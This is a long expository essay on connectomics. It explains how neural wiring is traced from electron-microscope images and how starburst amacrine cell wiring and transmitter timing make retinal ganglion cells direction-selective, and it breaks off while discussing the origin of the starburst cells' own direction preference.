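# Question-driven connectomics in the retina and the insect compass, and what it suggests for interpreting neural networks

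## How a neural circuit is traced and what can count as an answer

Connectomics maps the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the synapses between them, usually from electron-microscope images of very thin slices of brain tissue. The resulting map is called a connectome. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, trace the field back to the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose roughly 300 neurons researchers mapped by hand in the 1970s and 1980s, with felt-tip pens on printed micrographs. Researchers now have far larger maps of the adult fruit fly. The one in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) covers a fly's brain and nerve cord, about 160,000 neurons in all.

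Many researchers consult such maps as catalogues, but others trace a small circuit to decide between explanations of how it works. The mammalian retina contains cells that respond strongly to motion in one direction and weakly to motion in the opposite direction, and the fly's brain contains a ring of cells whose activity marks the direction the animal faces. In both cases, physiologists and theorists had proposed mechanisms that constrained which cells should connect to which. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour through its internal parts, face a similar choice between following one small circuit and cataloguing a whole network.

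### Neurons and synapses

A neuron has a cell body and thin branches called neurites. In the textbook case, branches called dendrites receive signals from other cells, and a single longer branch, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal away, often as brief electrical pulses called spikes. The signal passes to the next cell at a synapse. At a chemical synapse, the sending (presynaptic) side contains a cluster of vesicles, small spheres full of a transmitter chemical. When the neuron is active, some vesicles empty into the cleft between the two cells, and receptor molecules on the receiving (postsynaptic) side bind the transmitter. *Automated Detection of Synapses in Serial Section Transmission Electron Microscopy Image Stacks* gives sizes of 40 to 50 nanometres for a vesicle and 10 to 20 for the cleft.

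Excitation makes the receiving neuron more likely to send a signal of its own, and inhibition makes it less likely. The transmitter and the receptor together determine which occurs. Acetylcholine usually excites and GABA usually inhibits, while glutamate excites in most of the mammalian brain but often inhibits in the fly brain.

Some neurons don't follow the textbook pattern of receiving input through dendrites and sending output through an axon. The starburst amacrine cell, an interneuron of the retina, has no axon, and its radiating dendrites both receive input and release transmitter. Many neurons also have electrical synapses, or gap junctions, which are channels that let current flow directly between cells.

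### Why closeness under a light microscope is not enough

An ordinary light microscope cannot separate two objects less than 200 to 300 nanometres apart, or less than about 1,000 nanometres apart along the line of sight (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025, *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*). Neurites fill the tissue almost completely, and the thinnest are a few tens of nanometres across. Anatomists therefore stained only a few neurons and inferred a synapse wherever one neuron's axon appeared to overlap another's dendrite.

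That inference fails because neurites touch far more often than they connect. In *Exploring the retinal connectome*, Anderson, Jones and colleagues (2011) used electron micrographs of rabbit retina to follow one ganglion cell, an output neuron of the retina, along a stretch of bare membrane-to-membrane contact with an amacrine cell. The contact was at least 1,450 nanometres long, but they found no synapse between the two cells anywhere. The terminals of one type of bipolar cell, which carries signals inward from the photoreceptors, pressed directly against many ganglion cells and never synapsed onto them. The team had first expected neighbouring cells to be connected somewhere, in which case lower-resolution images might have been enough.

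Two other studies estimate how often neurites that come close together form a synapse. Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk (2011), in *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina*, inspected 9,260 places where the centre lines of a starburst cell and a ganglion cell came within 1.5 micrometres of each other. They classed 831 of these, about one in eleven, as probable synapses and another 2,650 as incidental touches. For cerebral cortex, *Simulation-based inference for efficient identification of generative models in computational connectomics* (2023) fitted a model to measured connection rates and estimated that an axon and a dendrite in the same one-micrometre cube form a synapse about 30% of the time. Briggman and colleagues also found places where a sheet of glia, the brain's supporting cells, separated two neurites by only tens of nanometres. Even the best conventional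 light microscope would probably have shown these neurites as touching.

Light microscopy can now get past its earlier resolution limit if the tissue is enlarged first. Tavakoli and colleagues embed tissue in a gel that swells about sixteenfold, which brings the effective resolution to around 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. Two people who traced 37 stretches of axon in the swollen tissue took a wrong path in one. However, researchers traced the circuits of the retina and the fly compass using electron microscopy.

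### From tissue to wiring diagram

Researchers first fix the tissue with chemicals such as glutaraldehyde, which lock its proteins in place. They then stain it with heavy metals, chiefly osmium, which bind to membranes and make them stand out under an electron microscope. A stain that marks only the surfaces of cells makes neurites easier to follow, but it leaves vesicles and other signs of a synapse invisible.

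The stained tissue, hardened in resin, is then cut and imaged in thin layers. In serial block-face imaging, the microscope scans the top of the block, a blade inside the vacuum chamber shaves off a layer about 23 nanometres thick, and the cycle repeats thousands of times. The alternative is to cut the slices beforehand and collect them on tape. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, used this method to cut nearly 28,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick, from about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. People watched the machine in shifts for twelve days, ready to stop it, because losing several neighbouring slices would have broken the path of every thin neurite that crossed the gap. Five microscopes then took about six months to image the slices, and software aligned the images into a single volume.

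A person or a machine can follow a neurite through that volume. A person usually draws a skeleton, a chain of points along the neurite's centre line, which takes much less time than outlining the neurite in every slice. A machine segments the volume instead. A neural network estimates which neighbouring voxels (three-dimensional pixels) belong to the same cell, and another program groups them into whole objects.

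Segmentation programs can split one neuron into pieces, which hides real connections, or merge two neurons, which creates false ones. Bae and colleagues began with 7,050 objects that together contained 17,753 fused neurons. Proofreaders correct such errors by hand, with growing help from software. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* that this correction has become the main cost of the whole procedure.

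The synapses must still be marked, using the vesicles, thickened membranes and cleft to identify them. In Bae and colleagues' volume, 96% of the synapses reported by automatic detection were real (its precision), and it found 89% of the real synapses (its recall). These figures matter most for claims that a connection is absent. If misses are independent, the detector will miss a one-synapse connection 11% of the time, but a three-synapse connection only about once in 750 cases (0.11 × 0.11 × 0.11).

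The end product is a table with a row for each sending neuron and a column for each receiving one. Each entry is the number of synapses from one to the other.

### What the images leave out

The number of synapses between two neurons is only a rough guide to the strength of their connection. A synapse's effect depends on how readily it releases transmitter, which receptors the receiving cell has there, and how that cell combines its inputs. Some synapses that look normal are silent. Two neurons joined by ten synapses may therefore influence each other less than two joined by five.

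The sign of a connection is also hard to see. In mammals, an expert can often tell an excitatory synapse from an inhibitory one by the shape of the vesicles or the symmetry of the membranes, but nobody can do this consistently by eye in insects. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a neural network on fly synapses whose transmitter was already known from molecular work. The network identified the transmitter correctly at 87% of synapses, and in 94% of neurons when the predictions for all of a neuron's synapses were combined by vote. It got only about a third of the known serotonin cell types right. Even when the transmitter is correctly identified, the receptor, which also affects the sign, remains unknown.

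Reconstructions often miss electrical synapses entirely. Anderson and colleagues had to rephotograph their sections at higher magnification before they could identify gap junctions with confidence. The omission can be serious because, as the 2016 review *Progress Towards Mammalian Whole-Brain Cellular Connectomics* stresses, the electrical network in *C. elegans* does not follow the chemical one.

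Another gap in what a wiring diagram shows is the effect of neuromodulators, chemicals that spread beyond single synapses and alter how whole groups of neurons respond. In *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, Diao, Elliott and colleagues (2017) write that wiring diagrams often reveal little about what a network does, partly because neuromodulators can reconfigure the circuit. The fly's central complex, the region that contains its compass, has many modulatory neurons, and *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021) reports that the function of almost all of them is unknown.

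### Adding activity to anatomy

Researchers can measure some of what the images lack before fixing the tissue. In calcium imaging, neurons carry a dye or an engineered protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the neuron is active. Researchers show the animal, or an isolated retina, a series of stimuli and film the responses. They then fix the same tissue, image it in the electron microscope, and use blood vessels and cell bodies as landmarks to find each recorded neuron. Bae and colleagues matched their two sets of images with about 2,900 landmarks, which lined up to within 3.8 micrometres on average.

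This step is necessary for motion-detecting cells in the retina, because one cannot tell from the shape of a direction-selective ganglion cell which direction it responds to. But calcium signals are slower than spikes and only indirectly related to them, and a recording from the cell body may not reflect what happens in each dendrite.

A cell's preferred direction is the direction of motion it responds to most strongly, and its null direction is the opposite one. To find them, Briggman and colleagues moved a bright bar across the retina in eight evenly spaced directions. They treated each response as an arrow pointing the way the bar had moved, with a length equal to the size of the response. The sum of the eight arrows pointed in the preferred direction.

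The usual measure of how sharply a cell distinguishes the two is the direction selectivity index, or DSI:

DSI = (preferred response − null response) / (preferred response + null response)

A cell that responds equally to motion in both directions has a direction selectivity index (DSI) of 0, and one that is silent in the null direction has a DSI of 1. Responses of 100 in the preferred direction and 46 in the null direction give 54/146, or about 0.37. A DSI of 0.5 means that the preferred response is three times the null response.

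The index does not depend on the overall size of the responses, so 10 and 4.6 also give 0.37, but it does depend on where zero is set. Adding a constant background of 50 to both responses in the original example lowers the DSI to 0.22, although the difference between them is unchanged. DSIs computed from spikes and from calcium signals are therefore not directly comparable.

### Targeted reconstruction and exhaustive mapping

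After staining and imaging a block of tissue, researchers must choose how much of it to trace. In targeted reconstruction, they trace only the neurons needed to test a stated hypothesis, while in exhaustive mapping they trace every neuron and synapse in a volume, a region or a brain, without a particular hypothesis in mind. Joesch, Mankus and colleagues (2016), in *Reconstruction of genetically identified neurons imaged by serial-section electron microscopy*, draw much the same distinction between "sparse" and "saturated" reconstruction, and argue that saturated reconstruction may be unnecessary for many purposes, such as comparing a circuit across several animals.

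Most projects fall between these two extremes. Briggman and colleagues imaged a whole block of retina but traced only a few dozen cells in it, starting from ganglion cells of known preferred direction and working back across their synapses. The other cells remained in the images, available for later tracing. Bae and colleagues had software segment everything in their cubic millimetre, a volume Francis Crick had used in 1979 as an example of what it was pointless to ask for. They then proofread the axons of only 1,433 of some 84,000 neurons. Many of the 1,433 were chosen for particular studies.

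Even the most comprehensive maps are incomplete. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (2025), which maps the fly's visual system, states that nobody can capture every connection in practice and that the aim was to capture the largest practical fraction. In Bates and colleagues' map, proofreaders have accounted for nearly all the expected neurons, but only 18% of the detected synapses have an identified cell on both sides, because many of the finest twigs have not yet been attached to a cell. If a connection seems to be missing from such a map, readers need to check how well the cells concerned have been traced.

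### When wiring resolves a hypothesis

Tracing answers a question when rival explanations predicted different wiring and the wiring that researchers then measured excluded at least one of them. Suppose a neuron receives stronger inhibition from cells on its left than from cells on its right. The cells on the left might make more synapses onto it, or both sides might make equal numbers, with those from the left individually stronger. Electrical recordings of the total inhibition cannot distinguish these possibilities, but counting synapses can. Equal counts would exclude the first explanation and unequal counts the second, though individual synapses might still differ in strength as well. Briggman and colleagues traced the starburst cells with a question of this form in mind.

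Many good uses of a connectome fall short of this standard. Kyllmann and Keesey's review sorts studies of the fly by what the wiring contributed. In one case, experimenters had already found neurons that make a fly walk forward when activated, and the connectome helped them confirm which cells these were, but there was no rival account to exclude. In the fly's visual system, connections revealed a third subtype of a neuron called Dm3 and suggested a circuit for detecting shapes, a hypothesis that later recordings tested. Work on the neurons that respond to courtship song comes closer to the standard, because the wiring favoured a model with a single interconnected network over one with separate parallel pathways for the different features of the song.

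Wiring that agrees with a hypothesis is weak evidence for it, and becomes weaker as the map grows. Kyllmann and Keesey note that the fly connectome combines dense local clusters with short paths between neurons, so anyone who looks for a route between two cells will often find one. A route has some value as evidence only if a competing explanation predicts that it should be missing or much thinner. Agreement is also weak evidence if the competing explanations differ in something the images do not show, such as synapse strength or the action of a neuromodulator.

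The absence of synapses can also be stronger evidence than their presence. If two well-traced neurons share no synapses, any explanation that requires direct chemical transmission between them is probably wrong. If they share fifty, the explanation gains support, but the synapses may be weak, of the wrong sign or inactive under the conditions that matter. Ruling out one explanation also doesn't prove its rival, since the true mechanism may be one that nobody has proposed. Experimenters therefore record from the traced cells, or silence and activate them, to test whether the surviving explanation predicts the results.

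## How starburst wiring makes retinal ganglion cells direction-selective

A direction-selective ganglion cell's responses to stationary light do not reveal its preferred direction. The cell fires a burst of spikes when a small spot of light is switched on or off almost anywhere in its receptive field, the area in which light can make it fire. Somewhere between the photoreceptors and the ganglion cell's output, a circuit must combine signals from neighbouring points in a way that depends on the order in which they arrive.

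### Inhibition as a veto

Barlow and Levick (1965), in *The mechanism of directionally selective units in rabbit's retina*, recorded from single ganglion cells and first ruled out some simple explanations for direction selectivity. Distortion by the eye's optics could not be the cause, because two cells with receptive fields in the same region could have opposite preferred directions. They also found no systematic change in response delay across the receptive field. Such a change might have made signals from successive points reach the ganglion cell together for one direction of motion and spread out in time for the other.

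They then moved an edge behind a slit, so that only a short stretch of the motion was visible. In ten cells, the narrowest slit at which the cell still responded differently to the two directions was between 0.1 and 0.4 degrees wide, although a whole receptive field could be more than four degrees across. The position of the slit made little difference. They concluded that the mechanism lies in small subunits, repeated perhaps a dozen or more times across each field.

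A subunit that prefers motion from point A to a neighbouring point B could detect the order of events in either of two ways. In an excitatory scheme, A's signal travels sideways with a delay and meets B's signal, and the next cell fires only when both arrive at once. In an inhibitory scheme, inhibition spreads sideways from B to the pathway that carries A's signal. When an object moves from B to A, the inhibition is already in place when A's signal arrives, and it blocks the response. When the object moves from A to B, A's signal passes before the inhibition arrives.

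To choose between the schemes, Barlow and Levick placed two narrow slits of light in the receptive field. They counted the spikes when each slit changed alone, then when the two changed one after the other. If inhibition is at work, the null order should produce fewer spikes than the two slits produce separately. Their averages for slits going dark were:

| Distance between slits (arcminutes) | Sum of the slits alone | Null order | Preferred order |
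|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.0 | 1.8 | 17.7 |
| 17 | 13.2 | 3.2 | 19.8 |
| 34 | 16.4 | 4.6 | 14.9 |
| 66 | 14.0 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

The null order gave fewer spikes than the sum at every distance. The preferred order gave more than the sum when the slits were close together, so some facilitation probably occurs too, but Barlow and Levick judged it the smaller effect. Responses varied widely, and each figure averages only four to seven of them.

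The inhibitory scheme also explained two odd results. A spot moving steadily in the null direction produced no spikes, but if the spot paused partway, the cell fired when it moved again, presumably because the inhibition had faded. Cells also fired for both directions near the edge of the receptive field that preferred motion crosses first, because a spot that stays within this rim never crosses the neighbouring points from which the inhibition would come.

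Later work found that the inhibition comes mainly from starburst amacrine cells, which lie deeper in the retina than horizontal cells. Barlow and Levick had tentatively attributed it to horizontal cells, which carry signals sideways close to the photoreceptors.

### What the paired recordings left open

By 2010 physiologists knew that the circuit needs starburst cells and that each starburst dendrite is itself direction-selective, responding best to motion from the cell body towards the dendrite's tip. The origin of that preference is a separate problem. They had also activated a starburst cell with one electrode while measuring the current in a ganglion cell with another. Fried, Münch and Werblin did this in 2002, and several groups repeated it around 2010, including Lee, Kim and Zhou in *Role of ACh-GABA cotransmission in detecting image motion and motion direction* (2010). Starburst cells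 on a ganglion cell's null side, the side from which null-direction motion arrives, inhibited it more strongly than those on the opposite side.

Suppose a ganglion cell's preferred direction is east and its null direction is west. Westward motion arrives from the east, so east is the null side. A starburst cell to the east reaches the ganglion cell with branches that point roughly west. Westward motion runs outward along those branches, so they release the most GABA, the inhibitory transmitter, during motion in the ganglion cell's null direction.

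Physiologists still did not know whether null-side starburst cells make more synapses onto the ganglion cell or individually stronger ones. They also did not know whether a synapse forms because of where the two cell bodies lie or because of the direction of the individual starburst branch. Paired recordings could not settle either question, because they measure only a starburst cell's total effect. Anatomists had tried counting close approaches between the cells under the light microscope, but only one of four studies found more from the null side.

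### Tracing back from the ganglion cells

Briggman and colleagues first used calcium imaging on 634 cell bodies in a patch of mouse retina 300 micrometres square. They found 25 On–Off direction-selective cells, which respond both when light appears and when it disappears. The cells' preferred directions fell into four groups at right angles, which the team labelled north, east, south and west. The team then fixed the retina, imaged the same patch in 13,000 steps, and traced the dendrites of six of the 25 cells: two north, two west, one east and one south.

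An On–Off ganglion cell has two layers of dendrites. One layer receives contacts from On starburst cells, which respond to light appearing, and the other from Off starburst cells. A starburst cell's output synapses lie on swellings along the outer third of its dendrites, and a swelling typically wraps around the ganglion cell dendrite it contacts. The team picked 24 of these wrap-around contacts on the six ganglion cells and followed each one back to a cell body. Every path ended at a starburst cell, 11 On and 13 Off. The team then traced most of the dendrites of these 24 cells, about 11% of the starburst cells in the volume.

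The stain marked only cell surfaces, so the team had to use shape to tell the 831 synapses from incidental touches. They counted a contact as a synapse if a swelling wrapped around the ganglion cell dendrite, and as incidental if a thin stretch of starburst dendrite merely touched it. To check this rule, they examined a second retina with a conventional stain. All 43 wrap-around contacts they inspected had the internal features of a synapse, and they saw none of these features at the incidental touches.

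For each of the 831 synapses, Briggman and colleagues compared the direction from the starburst cell body to the synapse with the ganglion cell's preferred direction. The average difference was 165°, close to exactly opposite (180°). The standard deviation was 52°, so the tendency to point the opposite way is strong but has many exceptions, especially on branches that point between the four main directions.

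They also counted synapses by the position of the starburst cell body. Cells within 45° of the null side made 524 synapses, and cells within 45° of the preferred side made 41, a ratio of nearly 13 to 1. The other 266 came from cells in between. The asymmetry is therefore at least partly in the number of synapses, though individual null-side synapses might also be stronger.

The ratio does not describe the average pair, because the team found their starburst cells by following synapses backwards, which favours well-connected cells. Comparing branches of a single starburst cell avoids this problem. In one Off cell, the northward branches mostly made synapses with the south-preferring ganglion cell. They overlapped heavily with the dendrites of a west-preferring and an east-preferring cell but did not form synapses with them.

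Some starburst trees are incomplete because the tracers followed only branches they could identify without doubt. This lowers the counts, but there is no obvious reason it would remove more branches pointing in one direction than in another.

### Branch direction or cell position

The direction of a starburst branch is usually correlated with the position of its cell body, since a starburst cell on the null side has to send a null-pointing branch to reach the ganglion cell. But when the starburst cell lies off to one side, its branches can reach the ganglion cell from different directions. For example, a starburst cell might lie due north of the ganglion cell whose null direction is west. The line from its cell body to the ganglion cell's runs south, at 90° to the null direction. One of its branches might run south-west to the western part of the ganglion cell's dendrites, while another runs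 south-east to the eastern part. The two branches would be equally likely to form synapses if only the positions of the cell bodies mattered, but the south-west branch would form more if branch direction mattered.

Briggman and colleagues made this comparison for every synapse. When the line between the cell bodies was 45° to 135° from the null direction, 75% of the synapses were on branches that pointed closer to the null direction than the line did. On average, these connected branches pointed 24° closer, with a standard error of about 3°. The team found no such bias when they pooled synapses with incidental touches. Branches pointing either way therefore touched the ganglion cell's dendrites about equally often, but the null-pointing ones formed more synapses.

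Branch direction thus affects which contacts become synapses, and Briggman and colleagues thought its role might be dominant. A developing retina cannot produce this wiring by matching cell types, because different branches of the same starburst cell connect to different ganglion cells. Some signal must act locally, through the branch's shape or activity. In *Differential Expression Analysis Identifies Candidate Synaptogenic Molecules for Wiring Direction-Selective Circuits* (2024), Tworig, Morrie and colleagues report from paired recordings in mice that the asymmetric synapses form around the tenth day after birth. They suspect that ganglion cells with different preferred directions make different molecules that help guide the wiring, and have begun to look for these molecules.

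### Which models survived

The tracing ruled out symmetric wiring in which only synaptic strength differs. It also counted against "push–pull" models, in which starburst cells inhibit the ganglion cell with GABA during null motion and excite it with acetylcholine during preferred motion. Supplying that excitation through ordinary synapses would require many starburst branches pointing in the preferred direction to contact the ganglion cell, but Briggman and colleagues found very few that did.

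The inhibitory veto that Barlow and Levick had inferred from spike counts now had a plausible anatomical basis. Null-pointing starburst branches formed synapses all over the ganglion cell's dendrites, on both the preferred and null sides. This fits the older finding that even very short movements produce direction-selective responses in most parts of the receptive field. It also fits the exception at the rim, where inhibition comes through branches whose cell bodies lie further inside the field. A spot confined to the rim largely fails to activate these branches. *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, a 2025 review of amacrine cells, still explains direction selectivity by this selective inhibition.

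Push–pull was still possible by another route. Bipolar cells also excite the ganglion cell, and Briggman and colleagues noted that other cells might inhibit their terminals in a direction-specific way, but the analysis did not cover those synapses. They also could not explain what happened to the acetylcholine.

### The missing acetylcholine synapses

Starburst cells release both GABA, which inhibits ganglion cells, and acetylcholine, which excites them. *Dendro-dendritic cholinergic excitation controls dendritic spike initiation in retinal ganglion cells* (2017) recorded from pairs of cells and used drugs to separate the two effects. In one pair, the starburst cell excited the ganglion cell, but inhibited it once the experimenters blocked acetylcholine receptors. In another pair, the starburst cell inhibited the ganglion cell, but excited it once they blocked GABA receptors.

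Starburst cells on every side of a ganglion cell excite it through acetylcholine, but only those on the null side strongly inhibit it through GABA. If acetylcholine acted only at the wrap-around synapses, its effects should be about as lopsided as those of GABA. Briggman and colleagues suggested that acetylcholine might instead act at only a minority of the synapses, drawn evenly from both sides, or diffuse to receptors beyond the synapse. Pottackal, Singer and Demb (2020), in *Receptoral Mechanisms for Fast Cholinergic Transmission in Direction-Selective Retinal Circuitry*, also describe GABA as acting through conventional synapses and acetylcholine as apparently acting outside them. However, slow diffusion was hard to reconcile with how quickly the acetylcholine currents rise.

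Sethuramanujam, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid multi-directed cholinergic transmission in the central nervous system*, traced 82 On starburst cells and dendrites from 32 On–Off ganglion cells in a different set of retinal images. Nobody had recorded from these ganglion cells, but the starburst synapses onto them were asymmetric enough to sort the cells into four groups, one for each main direction. This gives some support to the 2011 result from another piece of tissue.

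The team then looked for other ganglion cell dendrites near 191 wrap-around synapses. In nearly a third of cases, the same swelling touched a second direction-selective ganglion cell, and in 77% one lay within 2 micrometres. The second cell's preferred direction had no consistent relation to the first's. These side contacts had none of the thickened membranes that mark a synapse, so the team could not tell from images alone whether transmitter acted there.

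Recordings from neighbouring ganglion cells supplied the missing evidence. Even without stimulation, a starburst cell occasionally releases a single vesicle, which produces a small current in the receiving cell. Some of the acetylcholine currents appeared in two ganglion cells within about a millisecond of each other, far more often than expected by chance. The GABA currents never did. The synchrony in each pair matched the fraction of the two cells' dendrites that lay within 1 micrometre of each other. Using a fluorescent acetylcholine sensor, Sethuramanujam and colleagues also saw the acetylcholine released by single starburst cells fade over roughly the same distance.

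Acetylcholine from one vesicle therefore reaches several cells quickly, but only within about a micrometre. There were also too many release sites for a small minority of ordinary synapses to carry all the acetylcholine. Although the tracing was good, a table of synapses would be misleading here, because it would show almost no connection from a preferred-side starburst cell to a ganglion cell that it excites.

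It is harder to establish whether the acetylcholine itself carries direction information. Lee and colleagues found that two spots flashed in sequence produced a larger acetylcholine input in the preferred order than in the null order. But strong inhibition distorts measurements of excitatory current at the cell body. The acetylcholine sensor avoids that problem, though it responds slowly. Sethuramanujam and colleagues found small patches on the dendrites of individual ganglion cells where acetylcholine signals were direction-selective, but the preferred directions varied from patch to patch and were unrelated to the ganglion cell's own preference. The excitation was not directional when averaged over the whole cell. They tested only some types of On–Off cell, so others may differ.

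### Removing the starburst cell's direction preference

If ganglion cells are direction-selective because starburst branches release more GABA for one direction of motion, making that release equal in all directions should abolish the selectivity. *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses* (Hanson, Sethuramanujam et al., 2019) tested this prediction in mice whose starburst cells do not inhibit one another. Drugs blocked the signals from photoreceptors and bipolar cells, and a light-sensitive channel in the starburst cells let a moving spot activate them directly.

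They measured starburst output as the inhibitory current in a ganglion cell for eight directions of motion. Instead of comparing only the preferred and null responses, their index uses the sum of all eight response arrows:

index = |sum of the eight response arrows| / sum of the eight response sizes

The direction-selectivity index was 0.33 in normal retinas. Removing the inhibition between starburst cells lowered it only to 0.28, but when the team also bypassed the bipolar cells, it fell to 0.07, which is almost no direction preference.

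The ganglion cells kept firing even though they now received strong inhibition whichever way the spot moved. Their preferred directions did not change and their tuning was about as sharp as before, although each burst of spikes was shorter.

Hanson and colleagues explain this by the timing of the two transmitters. A spot moving in the preferred direction first reaches the preferred-side starburst cells, which supply acetylcholine but little GABA. Excitation therefore reaches the ganglion cell first, and the cell fires before inhibition arrives. A spot moving in the null direction first reaches the null-side starburst cells, which release both transmitters, so inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation. The delay between excitation and inhibition was longest for preferred motion and shrank steadily as the direction of motion turned towards null.

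They found the same pattern in normal retinas responding to ordinary light. When they blocked acetylcholine receptors, excitation arrived about 26 milliseconds later for every direction of motion, and its head start over inhibition in the preferred direction largely disappeared. At the speed they used, 1,000 micrometres per second on the retina, the stimulus moves about 25 micrometres in that time. Recordings from single starburst swellings had shown that each swelling responds to light centred about 25 micrometres closer to its own cell body, so the head start is roughly the size expected from the anatomy.

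The experiment refutes the idea that ganglion cells simply inherit their direction selectivity from starburst branches, but it depends on the wiring result. If starburst cells on all sides supplied GABA equally, inhibition would arrive together with the acetylcholine from either side, and excitation would not come first for motion in either direction. The same asymmetric wiring therefore supports two mechanisms, one based on the amount of inhibition and the other on when it arrives. The inhibitory scheme of 1965 had already included timing, since inhibition arrived too late to veto the response to preferred motion.

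The two mechanisms also help explain why blocking acetylcholine receptors had often left direction selectivity intact. The difference in the amount of inhibition could have been enough to preserve it, although many physiologists had concluded that acetylcholine merely boosts the response. In normal retinas, Hanson and colleagues found that the earliest spikes were more sharply tuned than those at the peak of the response, but the direction estimated from them varied about twice as much from trial to trial. They attribute the early spikes mainly to timing and the later ones mainly to the amount of inhibition. A computer model of the ganglion cell reproduced this division.

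The conditions were artificial. Direct activation may not engage all the processes that normally operate in starburst dendrites, and blocking bipolar cells left acetylcholine as the only source of excitation. The result shows that timing can be enough, but not how much it contributes in ordinary vision.

### Changing the inputs and the wiring

Huang, Taylor and Protti (2026), in *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs*, varied the amount and timing of the inputs independently by replacing the synapses with a computer. An electrode measured a mouse ganglion cell's voltage *V* and injected current to imitate open synaptic channels, with an update 40,000 times a second:

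*I* = *G*exc × (*V* − 0 mV) + *G*inh × (*V* + 75 mV)

*G*exc and *G*inh are the strengths of excitation and inhibition at each moment. Excitation pulls the voltage towards 0 millivolts, and inhibition pulls it towards −75. The team based both on earlier recordings from direction-selective cells in rabbits.

With the full pattern, the 37 cells fired about 16 spikes for simulated preferred motion and almost none for null motion. When the team removed the inhibition that motion normally evokes, null motion produced 6.7 spikes. When they applied the strong null-direction inhibition for every direction, the cells hardly fired. The team then held the strength of both inputs constant and varied only the timing of inhibition. The cells still had a DSI of 0.69, meaning their preferred response was about five times their null response. On the arrow-based index they scored 0.35, compared with 0.55 for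 the full pattern.

The experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the claim that timing alone can produce direction selectivity, but it probably exaggerates the effect of timing in the mouse. The onset of inhibition shifted by 500 milliseconds between the preferred and null directions, while the head start that Hanson and colleagues traced to acetylcholine was only about 25 milliseconds. The cells that Huang and colleagues could identify were ordinary ganglion cells with one layer of dendrites, not On–Off direction-selective cells. The experiment therefore tests how a typical ganglion cell responds to such inputs and leaves out the local processing in a direction-selective cell's dendrites.

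Huang and colleagues also found weaker selectivity when excitation was the same for all directions. Researchers still dispute whether real excitation varies with direction. Recordings in rabbits suggested that it does, but imaging of glutamate, the bipolar cells' transmitter, showed no such variation in mice. More recently, researchers have reported directional output from some bipolar cells in mice. In that work, starburst cells excite the bipolar terminals during preferred motion, and other amacrine cells inhibit them during null motion. If this is right, a form of push–pull does exist, through the bipolar route that the 2011 tracing had not ruled out.

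Researchers can now use better sensors to observe the inhibitory side of the circuit more directly. Earlier experiments had mostly inferred GABA release from currents in ganglion cells. *iGABASnFR2 is an improved genetically encoded protein sensor of GABA* (2026) reports that this fluorescent sensor reliably detects direction selectivity in the retina.

*Activity-dependent development of synaptic circuits mediates direction selectivity in an axis-specific manner* (2025) reports the closest thing to an experiment on the wiring itself. The experimenters studied mice that lack β2, an acetylcholine receptor subunit that the developing retina needs for normal spontaneous activity. In adults, ganglion cells that prefer horizontal motion were less sharply tuned, while those that prefer vertical motion were largely normal. The experimenters isolated the directional part of the inhibition by subtracting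 the inhibitory current during preferred motion from that during null motion. This directional part was smaller than normal in the horizontal cells and unchanged in the vertical ones.

Paired recordings then showed that at least part of the defect was in the connection from starburst cells. Starburst branches pointing in the null direction inhibited the horizontal cells less than in normal mice. Weaker asymmetry therefore accompanied weaker direction selectivity, as the wiring account predicts, and the vertical cells in the same mice served as a comparison. However, the mice had lacked the receptor throughout development, so other changes in the circuit may have contributed. The recordings also measured only the total inhibition from each starburst cell, so they can't show whether the horizontal cells had lost synapses or kept weakened ones. Finding out would require tracing the circuit in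 these mice and counting the synapses.

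## Where the starburst cell's own direction preference comes from

The wiring onto ganglion cells can make them direction-selective because starburst branches already release more GABA for one direction of motion than for the other. In 2002, Euler, Detwiler and Denk observed this preference in the branches by filling starburst cells with a calcium dye and moving patterns of light across the retina. Calcium rose most near the tips of the branches, where the output synapses lie. It rose more when the pattern moved outward, from the cell body towards the tip, than when it moved inward. Different sectors of one cell could respond independently, so a starburst cell has no single preferred direction.

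Bipolar cells supply most of the starburst cell's excitation, and early measurements suggested that they respond equally to motion in all directions. If so, the preference must arise between the bipolar cells' output and the starburst cell's output. Physiologists have looked for its cause in the electrical properties of the dendrite, in inhibition from neighbouring cells and in the timing of the bipolar inputs.

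### Delays, channels and inhibition

A delay within the dendrite could in principle be enough to produce the direction preference. A voltage change that starts near the cell body takes longer to reach the tip than one that starts halfway along the branch. When a spot moves outward, it triggers the inner inputs first, and their slower signals reach the tip together with the later signals from inputs further out. When the spot moves inward, the signals from the outer inputs have begun to fade at the tip before those from the inner inputs arrive. Tukker, Taylor and Smith built a computer model in 2004 that works this way and needs no special wiring.

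However, the same reasoning gives the wrong answer at the cell body. Signals from the outer inputs travel furthest to get there, so inward motion should produce the larger voltage, but recordings show that outward motion does. In *A Dendrite-Autonomous Mechanism for Direction Selectivity in Retinal Starburst Amacrine Cells*, Hausselt, Euler and colleagues (2007) also objected that models without voltage-sensitive channels produce only small differences between the two directions, and that these differences depend heavily on the stimulus. But direction-selective ganglion cells distinguish the directions over a wide range of speeds and contrasts.

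Hausselt and colleagues proposed that voltage-sensitive channels in the dendrite create the preference. They could place an electrode only at the cell body, where signals from branches pointing in opposite directions largely cancel during ordinary motion. So they showed rabbit starburst cells rings of light that expanded from the cell body or contracted onto it, making the motion outward along every branch or inward along every branch. The peak depolarisation at the cell body was about 1.4 millivolts larger for expanding rings than for contracting ones.

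The shape of the response also differed. The brightness at each point rose and fell as a sine wave, so a linear system would have produced a sine wave of the same frequency. During expanding rings, however, the voltage rose steeply. This distortion changed when the team held the cell body at different voltages, as expected if voltage-sensitive channels caused it.

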